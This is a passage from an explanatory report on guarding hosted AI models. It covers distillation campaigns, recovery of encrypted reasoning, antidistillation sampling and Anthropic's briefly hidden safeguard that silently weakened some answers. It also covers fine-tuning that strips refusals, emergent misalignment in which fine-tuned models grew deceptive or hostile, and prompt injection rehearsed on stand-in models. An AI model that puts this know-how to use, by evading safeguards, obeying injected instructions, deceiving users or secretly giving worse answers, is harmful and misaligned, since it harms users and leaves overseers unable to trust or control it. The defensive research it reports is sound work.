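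Copiers have also found more natural-looking sources of data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. Those requests came from people with real tasks, so they presumably lacked the repetition that gave away earlier campaigns. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. A buyer of transcripts need not send the provider any requests, so the provider can't detect the buyer by monitoring traffic.

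The most encouraging case is a safeguard specific to cybersecurity. Z.AI's researchers tried to collect Claude Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems, but gave up because Fable's classifiers interfered so much. Anthropic saw them switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Z.AI therefore still collected cybersecurity answers shortly before it released GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills Anthropic later compared to those of Mythos. When a provider protects only its best model, copiers can use its older models or its competitors' models instead.

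Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. Vetting may have deterred copiers, but they also had less reason to try while other strong models were available to the public.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary of its models' reasoning. With Fable 5, it also began to paraphrase some of the remarks that the model writes between actions when it works as an agent. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a company document, Anthropic tested these defences by training models on real transcripts and measuring how much the models improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against people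 who try to get round them.

The timing of tests is another problem. Javaheri and colleagues found that earlier studies had tested student models straight after distillation, whereas a real AI developer would then train its model further with reinforcement learning. That training can build only on problems that the model already solves at least some of the time.

A model's pass@k is its chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. Its pass@64 is 6%, so it is unlikely to produce a solution to learn from in 64 attempts. If imperfect copied reasoning raises its success rate to one in 50, its pass@64 rises to 73%. An ordinary test would show almost no improvement, because the student still fails 98% of the time, but it is now far better prepared for reinforcement learning.

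In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone usually raised accuracy more than distillation alone, but distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy.

They then trained a student model, a Llama with 3 billion weights, on reasoning that another small model had reconstructed from a teacher's summaries and answers. At first the student did worse than one trained on the teacher's full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two scored about the same on the harder mathematics tests, and both beat a student trained without distillation. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, whose full reasoning the team had obtained for comparison.

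These student models were tiny by commercial standards and learned only mathematics. On an easier test, which the team left out of its main comparison, training on reconstructed reasoning sometimes made the student forget more. But the main result still seriously weakens the case for using summaries as a barrier to copying, because the companies accused of large campaigns can afford reinforcement learning.

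Providers could put less information in summaries and answers, but honest customers need that information too. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for a mathematical proof. A researcher and a copier may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would make it less useful to both.

Summaries can also mislead readers. Panfilov and colleagues compared one of Claude Opus 4.8's summaries with the reasoning it summarised. The summary described an orderly attempt at a competition problem, but the model had started by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer. A teacher or evaluator checking whether the model could work out the solution would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

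### How encrypted reasoning leaked

In a long conversation, a model often needs the reasoning from its earlier turns. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic encrypt this reasoning and send it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next request. The customer can't read or alter the encrypted block, but the provider's servers can decrypt it for the model. This saves the providers the cost and complexity of storing all the reasoning on their own servers.

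The encryption protected each block's content but did not tie the block to its source. Panfilov and colleagues found that providers accepted blocks in new conversations and from different customers, and often let a different model read them. The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported part of this weakness in May 2026. He said the providers did not acknowledge any security implications.

Moving reasoning between models was especially damaging, because a provider's strongest model might refuse to reveal its reasoning while a cheaper, less protected model from the same company could disclose it. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this at all three companies with ordinary API access. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered reasoning closely matched the length the providers reported. The team estimated that recovering 10,000 pieces of reasoning at Anthropic's prices would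 cost about $720, in addition to the cost of generating them.

Claude Fable 5 was an exception, because none of the other Claude models the team tested in July could read its reasoning, though all of them could read Opus 4.8's. So Anthropic had already isolated its best public model, but not the strong models just below it.

Anthropic says that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, used the same kind of weakness to recover Claude's hidden reasoning by moving it into new conversations.

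Encrypted reasoning also exposed honest customers' sensitive data. Developers often publish logs of their agents' work, which can contain encrypted blocks that the developers can't inspect. Panfilov and colleagues decoded the blocks in 6,708 public logs and found at least one real sensitive item in 4.9% of them. The logs from genuine users, rather than test runs, contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords, among other items. Of the 704 items from those users, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so a developer could have removed every visible secret and still published one. The team told the providers before publishing, and afterwards could no longer carry out the same attacks.

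### What preserved thinking closes

Anthropic's most detailed public response is called preserved thinking. The API now checks that each block of reasoning a customer sends back comes with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let the API drop the affected reasoning and continue.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers, explains that the company started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. The rules depend on the model:

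| Model | Check applies to accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Check applies to older accounts | Reasoning works only in the account that produced it, or a linked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic also limits which models can read one another's reasoning. Opus 5.5, for example, can't read Fable 5.1's. On most recent models, the API can ignore reasoning from another account that is no longer in good standing, so a copier can't simply carry saved transcripts from a banned account to a new one.

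Together, these rules close the routes that Panfilov and colleagues described, at least on the newest models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers shows that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models can still read one another's reasoning, though Anthropic has blocked the specific attacks the team reported.

A more basic limit is that a model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only semi-hidden, since someone may still get the model to reveal it. Preserved thinking makes this much harder because the copier has to extract the reasoning from a strongly protected model, within the original conversation.

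Preserved thinking also doesn't protect the output customers are meant to see. Alibaba's operators got Claude to write out its reasoning in its visible answers, so they didn't need to decrypt anything. Classifiers may catch such requests, but a copier can also train on ordinary answers or reconstruct reasoning from them. Anthropic's September report ends too early to show whether copying fell after the change.

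Honest developers have to adapt their software. Agents that work for hours usually shorten the record of their earlier steps to save space, and some programs add reminders or change the available tools partway through. All of these changes can now cause errors. Dropping the reasoning avoids the errors, but the model may then have to redo some of its thinking, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of tokens a customer pays for. Anthropic offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools, which solve part of the problem but make customers more dependent on the company.

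Removing private information has also become more awkward. A developer who deletes a password from a conversation must also delete all the reasoning that follows the password's first appearance, and the model then continues without that reasoning. But tying reasoning to an account makes a leaked log less dangerous, because a stranger can't use another account to decode the reasoning in it. Customers also save money when conversations stay unchanged, since the API can reuse more of its earlier processing.

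### Spoiling answers as training data

A provider can also alter a model's output so that a student learns badly from it. The best-known method comes from Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Antidistillation sampling shifts the model's probabilities towards tokens that should harm a student's training, while trying to keep the text close to what the model would have written anyway. In simplified form:

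new weight of a token = p × exp(λ × d)

Here p is the token's original probability, d is the estimated harm to a student model that trains on the token, and λ is the strength of the defence. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns them back into probabilities. The provider can't see the copier's model, so it estimates d using its own student model.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and only the second would harm a student, with d equal to 1. When λ is 1, the probabilities become 36% and 64%, so the model usually picks the token that was originally less likely. Increasing λ harms the student more but also moves the provider's own answers further from what its model would otherwise produce.

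Savani and colleagues reported that the method made the teacher's reasoning less useful for training students while preserving the teacher's performance. Later tests by Javaheri and colleagues were less favourable. They applied the method at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The student did worse at all three strengths immediately after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings nearly matched one trained on unaltered reasoning and outperformed a model that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it left the teacher with little of its original performance. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company that sells access to its model.

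Other researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) finds that antidistillation sampling and another method, DOGe, made teachers less accurate on tests of general knowledge. Rewriting the teacher's reasoning raised its accuracy, while students trained on the rewritten text scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, which is close to what guessing would score. This result is much better for the defender, but the students were tested straight after distillation, so their scores don't show how they would perform after reinforcement learning.

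Copiers may also notice that something is wrong with the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make the damage less obvious by altering the few sentences that matter most to the rest of the model's reasoning. Models trained on the altered text learned less. A copier can still discard answers that fail a test, and rephrasing the rest may remove subtle patterns.

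### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June shows the risk of weakening a model's answers without telling the user. The system card, which documents the model's testing and safeguards, disclosed that the model would give less effective help with some work on building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that this intervention was "not visible to the user" and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

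According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the hidden safeguard applied to "frontier LLM development". The card's current text gives examples such as systems for training very large models and the design of AI chips. Some news reports, including WinBuzzer's, said instead that the safeguard applied to suspected distillation. Fable 5's distillation classifier was separate and, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day, passed requests to Opus 4.8.

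The two safeguards had related aims, since Anthropic wanted to avoid helping rivals that lacked adequate protections. But the hidden safeguard could also affect people who weren't trying to copy Claude. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected that it could silently damage many kinds of work, including some of his own.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for any refusal. In a statement reproduced in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff", but warned that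 visible safeguards might flag more harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether.

Hidden changes particularly harm people who test models. Suppose an evaluator asks 500 questions and a hidden safeguard turns ten correct answers into wrong ones. The model's score falls by two percentage points, which may be enough to change its rank, and the evaluator will attribute the drop to the model's ability. In a safety test, the same mistake could make a model look less dangerous than it is in the hands of someone who can bypass the safeguard.

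Three months after Anthropic's apology, the US agencies advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. The advice concerns suspected copiers, not everyone who asks about a particular subject, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would have the same problem as Fable's early users.

The agencies do have a reason to prefer subtle defences. Anthropic describes one developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Clear refusals make such testing easier, and a copier that is banned knows to move to another account. A copier that receives spoiled answers instead might waste weeks on them.

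Most of the people a provider suspects may be innocent. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector flags 90% of the copiers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers. Those customers can complain or use another model if the safeguard is visible, but if it secretly alters answers, some will rely on bad ones without knowing it. Secret alteration is therefore hard to justify for accounts that are merely suspicious. It makes more sense when the provider has strong evidence tying an account to a particular copying campaign, though even then a reseller may be using the account to serve innocent people.

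### Sharing evidence between companies

No single company can see a copier's full activity, so the US government wants companies to pool what they know. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, the White House promised in its April memo to share information about foreign distillation campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate. In their September advisory, the agencies recommend comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and the services that combine many models.

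Anthropic's findings suggest that sharing intelligence between companies could help. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying one reseller can expose several of its customers. If Anthropic had warned the other American company when Z.AI abandoned Fable, that company might have recognised the same researchers or the same kinds of problems. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with other companies where appropriate, but its report doesn't measure how many campaigns this has stopped.

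A Lawfare commentary argued that the White House plan was unlikely to worry Chinese developers much. They can open accounts with new names and payment details, and some now have a more durable source of data. MiniMax, for instance, set up a reselling service through a company with no obvious connection to it. Anthropic believes the service was meant to collect other people's conversations with American models. A shared list of bad accounts would catch the service only if investigators linked it to MiniMax.

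Sharing also makes mistakes more serious. A customer wrongly accused by one provider might lose access to several models at once, with no obvious place to appeal. To reduce that risk, companies would need to share the evidence behind an accusation, but this could give competitors more information about customers and their work. Technical details such as payment patterns and network addresses reveal less than conversations do, but copiers can change them more easily, and they are more likely to implicate someone who merely used the same reseller.

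### Have defences delayed Chinese models?

A Reuters report in November gives the strongest public suggestion that the defences are working. Z.AI had planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One unnamed person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

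This fits Anthropic's account of Z.AI giving up on Fable's cybersecurity answers. The source also had little obvious reason to flatter American companies. But the claim rests on one person, who did not say how much of the delay the safeguards had caused. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion weights, compared with 750 billion in the model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4, and training a model that large can easily take longer than planned.

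A US rule that took effect at almost the same time, on 19 November, requires licences for much of the overseas computing power that Chinese companies had been using. The rule is too recent to explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, but the same source said the rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Any further delay will therefore be hard to attribute to the safeguards.

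Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That forecast is about chips and doesn't measure the effect of defences against distillation. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 four days after the chip rule took effect, so the safeguards may have delayed its largest model without stopping it from improving a smaller one.

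## Can customers fine-tune a hosted model without removing its safeguards?

A customer who fine-tunes through an API gets an altered version of the provider's own model, which stays on the provider's servers, whereas distillation produces a separate model. Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, sometimes by accident. Providers check the training data and the finished model, but in the most thorough published test, an automated auditor caught only 56% of attacks that ordinary data filters miss. Hosted fine-tuning is also becoming less available. OpenAI is closing its service, and Anthropic's lapsed during 2026.

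### What the customer changes and what the provider keeps

The customer uploads a file of sample requests paired with the desired answers, and the provider trains the model on them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a file needs at least ten examples, and improvements usually appear with 50 to 100. Companies use fine-tuning to get answers in a fixed format, sort documents into categories, or correct a model that keeps misreading an instruction.

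Fine-tuning a hosted model gives customers more control than text access but less than holding the weights. They can change how the model behaves, but the provider can refuse a fine-tuning job and monitor the resulting model. *Surgery* (2026) points out that this arrangement also leaves the provider fully responsible for the safety of a model that a customer has partly trained.

Fine-tuning minimises the negative log-likelihood, the same loss that someone copying a model would use, but it trains the provider's own model. The loss covers only the customer's examples. A change to the weights that makes the answers in those examples more likely lowers the loss, even if it also makes the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, so nothing in the training prevents that change.

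Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals because safety training teaches the model when to refuse without deleting what it knows about, say, poisons. A developer may use thousands or millions of examples to train this behaviour, yet Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, largely removed it with 100 or fewer, and concluded that safety training makes fairly superficial changes. Harmless data can have a similar effect because a typical customer's file contains only helpful answers. The model may forget part of its earlier training or learn that helpfulness matters more than caution.

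### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and also fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model whose weights they had downloaded. They gave each model 330 requests that broke OpenAI's or Meta's rules and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst grade. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions.

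| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2, 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2, 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmless examples | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2, harmless examples | 0.3% | 16.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and, as far as the team could tell, did not set off any of OpenAI's checks. The harmless examples weakened the safeguards less, but they may matter more in practice because the customer has no reason to check for the damage. A company that fine-tunes a tutoring chatbot for schools will test whether it teaches well, but may never test how it responds to dangerous requests.

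GPT-4's safeguards were no more resistant to fine-tuning. Zhan, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 340 examples in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). They estimated the total cost at under $245, more than half of it for writing the harmful requests. On 59 test requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%, so an attacker would have kept nearly all of GPT-4's ability.

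Zhan and colleagues had worked with OpenAI, which then began to filter some harmful prompts, but their examples still got through when they tried again. A month later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) found that the filter did block openly harmful datasets on GPT-4. Harmless datasets passed, and fine-tuning on them raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a scale of one to five, so customers could still weaken the safeguards by accident.

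### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Later experiments found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also damage its behavior outside that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting that an unhappy spouse hire a hitman.

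This is called emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. In other researchers' experiments, fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports produced the same effect, at rates of up to 40%.

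Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals in the 2023 experiments. Models trained to stop refusing did not become hostile in general, and models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests. A provider that only counts how often a fine-tuned model refuses would miss emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for a security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. They suspect that the model learns an apparent intention to harm the user from the examples, as well as the code itself.

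Fine-tuning can also make larger and newer models less aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code had this effect on two GPT models and two large Qwen models, including one with 397 billion weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found the biggest rise in deception, of 23.1 percentage points. Across open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, those that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. The correlation was −0.60, so starting alignment accounts for roughly a third of the variation. This correlation may just reflect that some models change more under any fine-tuning.

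The effect is uneven, though. An earlier study cited in the same paper saw no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A provider might use this to choose which questions to test.

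*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that further training on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when those answers came from a different field. The researchers caution that this applies to emergent misalignment and not to every kind of bad behaviour. The provider also has to notice the misalignment before it can apply this remedy.

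### Controls before and during training

A provider can start by limiting who may fine-tune. OpenAI's recent restrictions depend on whether an organisation has used the service before, which is weak evidence of its intentions. Microsoft and Google approve customers individually for some models. This resembles the vetting for cybersecurity tiers, but no published figures show how many customers who intend misuse it keeps out.

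Next, the provider screens the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the process for OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft automatically checks the file for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the job fails if the file contains too much. To protect customers' privacy, Microsoft runs the evaluations in private workspaces and keeps only the final verdict on the model. The customer learns which categories caused a failure, which helps an honest company fix its data but also gives an attacker a hint about how to pass the screening.

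Screening tools vary widely in how many harmful examples they catch. Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, given the rules and asked to judge the examples, flagged all 100. But *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) both show that checking examples one at a time cannot catch every harmful dataset. A customer can also upload a harmful dataset unknowingly. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that text from a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment even when the text shows no visible sign of harm.

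Restrictions on dataset size and training method offer limited protection. OpenAI requires at least ten examples, but ten were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Google Cloud caps text datasets at 10 million examples, which limits the load on its servers but doesn't stop a customer from removing safeguards with a small dataset. Google also restricts customers to adapters, small sets of added numbers that it trains while keeping the original weights fixed. Adapter training can still cause emergent misalignment, as it did in the Qwen models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. Those adapters were larger than Google allows, so very small ones might be safer.

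A more useful control is for the provider to mix its own safety examples into every fine-tuning job, so that the model is also trained to refuse harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers was 91.8%. Including 100 safety examples in the training data reduced that to 23.0%, which was still more than 12 times the original model's rate. When the other training data was harmless, 250 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 750 more made no further difference.

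Other researchers try to make a model's safeguards harder to remove before customers can fine-tune it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues for this approach because repairing a model afterwards is hard. The provider may not know which examples caused the damage or how the model changed, and the customer may fine-tune it again. Strengthening the model in advance also leaves the service unchanged for customers. However, according to *Safety Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, existing defences of this kind fail when an attacker keeps training the model.

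### Tests of the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the customer's private version in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in any category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft runs similar tests by simulating conversations with the model, and customers can't change its thresholds. OpenAI's categories don't include deception, the behaviour that increased most when researchers repeated the insecure-code experiment.

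A fine-tuned model can answer standard tests safely and still misbehave in circumstances that only its customer knows about. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to investigate fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and design tests based on what it found. It then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

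The team tested the auditor on eight kinds of attack, all of which got past ordinary content filters, and on five harmless fine-tuned models. The auditor examined each model 20 times. The table shows how many attacks it caught with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% or 5% of the harmless audits.

| What the auditor could do | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
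| Run a standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both, and question the models | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, with the test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Neither the data nor a standard test reveals much alone, so a provider that relies on the two separately will miss most attacks of this kind. The best result is more than double what either achieves. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, where one false alarm is enough to produce it. Some of the false alarms were useful, since the auditor marked down harmless fine-tunes partly because the training had weakened their safety, which an honest customer would want to know.

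A detection rate of 56% may still be valuable, because fine-tuning jobs are far rarer than ordinary requests and a provider can afford to examine each one. If 50 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would flag 28 of them and about 100 honest ones. A few staff could review that many. The other 22 would pass, and an attacker who could keep trying would do better still. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

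1 − 0.562³ = 82%

The provider can lower that chance by closing an account after the first serious detection, but this works only if the attacker can't easily open another.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A hosted model that passes its tests remains under observation. The provider can screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, as it does for its ordinary models. It can also look inside. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a probe, a very small program that reads the model's hidden state after a request and estimates the chance that the request is harmful. A simple probe computes

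chance of harm = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers learned from earlier examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The provider blocks or reviews any request above a chosen threshold.

The probes detected more than 99% of the harmful requests in the tests, with a low to moderate rate of false alarms, and did better than asking a separate frontier model to screen the requests. They cost very little to run. They also worked on fine-tuned models they had not seen before, which matters because every customer's version is different. But the benchmark covered only one family of attacks, and the researchers had not trained the probes for another that appeared at about the same time. On the available evidence, monitoring a model in use catches more than auditing it beforehand, but the two studies used different attacks and nobody has compared the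 methods directly.

Finally, the provider can withdraw a fine-tuned model, either directly or by retiring the base model it was built on. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with customers' fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last customers lose the right to start new training jobs.

### What customers can still fine-tune

Most of the narrowing during 2026 looks like ordinary retirement of old products. The table shows what the providers have announced.

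| Provider | Models open to fine-tuning | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, for remaining customers only | Service closing in stages |
| Microsoft | OpenAI models, including GPT-5 for approved customers, and some open-weight models | GPT-5 added, older GPT models being retired |
| Google | Gemini models up to 3.5 Flash, and some open-weight models | Newer Gemini models added |
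| Anthropic, through Amazon | None, it appears | Claude 3 Haiku retired |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models | Llama models closed to new training |

OpenAI tightened its rules a second time on 2 July, when it stopped new training by organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI gives no safety reason for the closure in its timeline. A developer who posted the company's email in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money.

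OpenAI's models remain available for fine-tuning elsewhere. In May, Microsoft (2026) opened reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in what it calls "gated" form. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method where the customer supplies a grader instead of example answers. The model tries each task several times, and training makes the highest-scoring attempts more likely. Microsoft also plans to keep customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, two and a half months after OpenAI's shutdown.

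Google, by contrast, has expanded fine-tuning. In December 2025 it offered fine-tuning for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. By June 2026 it had added Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, according to a trade news item, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). Despite its title, the item lists only the older 2.5 version of Pro. Not everybody could fine-tune the added models. That month a developer of software for live interviews posted an *Allowlist request* on Google's forum, saying that only the 2.5 models appeared in his account and that he had run out of ways to improve the newer model by rewording its instructions.

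Anthropic only ever offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model of that generation. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon's cloud platform as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, and customers could fine-tune the model in only one region. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Amazon stopped accepting new training jobs for it there in March 2026 and removed the model in September. In July, Amazon's list of models that customers could fine-tune included no other Claude model.

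Hosts of open-weight models offer a wider choice. In May, Microsoft listed models from Qwen, Meta and Mistral for fine-tuning, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. The 397-billion-weight Qwen experiment ran on Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab. Amazon is an exception, because all seven Llama models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* were closed to new training by October.

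### A fine-tuned hosted model or a downloaded one?

Someone planning harm would pay about the same to remove refusals from a hosted model as from one with downloadable weights. It cost less than $250 for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2. Hosting a model also doesn't make the refusals themselves more robust. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals more than Llama 2's.

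The hosted route is much riskier for the attacker, though, because it leaves a training file and a payment record with a company that can test the model, put a probe on it and delete it. No company can do this with a downloaded model. The provider's external safeguards also survive the training. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called fine-tuning services "fundamentally at odds" with the safeguards in the original models, which is right only about refusals.

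An attacker would have good reason to choose a hosted model only if it could do something that no downloadable model could. GPT-4 could in 2023, when it was far ahead of Llama 2. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, no longer has such an advantage, because the best open-weight models released since are stronger. A frontier model with unusual abilities in hacking or biology would have one, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets ordinary customers fine-tune such models.

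That caution means outside evaluators lose a way to find hidden abilities, and businesses have to choose between the best models and ones they can adapt. Many businesses will fine-tune an open-weight model themselves instead. If they accidentally weaken its refusals, they may never find out, because no provider tests the result.

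## Can access to one model be used to prepare attacks carried out elsewhere?

Attackers already use hosted models to prepare attacks that they carry out elsewhere. Sometimes the target is another AI system, such as an assistant that reads a company's email. More often it is a company or a person, and attackers use the model to help plan, write or test parts of the attack. The model's provider can't see the harm happen, and the requests used to prepare the attack may look like ordinary work.

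Providers have blocked some ways of attacking AI systems by giving customers less feedback. To counter attacks on companies and people, they rely on stronger safeguards in the general tier and on records that let them reconstruct what a customer did. Neither approach does much to stop an attacker who gives the harmless parts of a job to a well-protected model and the rest to an unprotected one.

### Rehearsing an attack on another AI system

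MITRE's ATLAS catalogue breaks the preparation into steps. The attacker first gets a stand-in for the target model by training one on similar data, copying the target through its API, or downloading a published model. The attacker then uses the stand-in to craft inputs that make a model misbehave, and tests them before sending anything to the real target.

One common attack on language models is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An agent that follows them may send the attacker its user's private messages, and the user may never know what the agent read.

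An attack that works on the stand-in often works on the target too, because models that learned similar tasks from similar data tend to rely on the same patterns and make some of the same mistakes. The attack carries over better when the two models are more alike, and they may even be identical. MITRE points out that many products run on the same hosted models, so someone with an ordinary API account can use it to look for a model's weaknesses and then attack an application built on that model.

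Attackers can get around limits on a target model by practicing on another model, where the target's owner doesn't see their failures. Suppose one attempt in 50 succeeds, and the owner blocks anyone who fails five times. Someone who attacks the target directly has about a 10% chance of success. Trying 100 variations on a stand-in model first gives an 87% chance of finding one that works there. If half of such attacks also work on the target, the attacker's first message to it has a 43% chance of succeeding.

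MITRE gives the rating "demonstrated" to building a stand-in model, transferring an attack from it and testing the attack beforehand. It has a higher rating, "realized", for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, so the evidence for these three comes mainly from researchers. The lack of known incidents is only weak reassurance, because MITRE also warns that testing is hard to detect. Such testing may take very few requests or happen entirely on the attacker's own copy.

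### Why feedback matters

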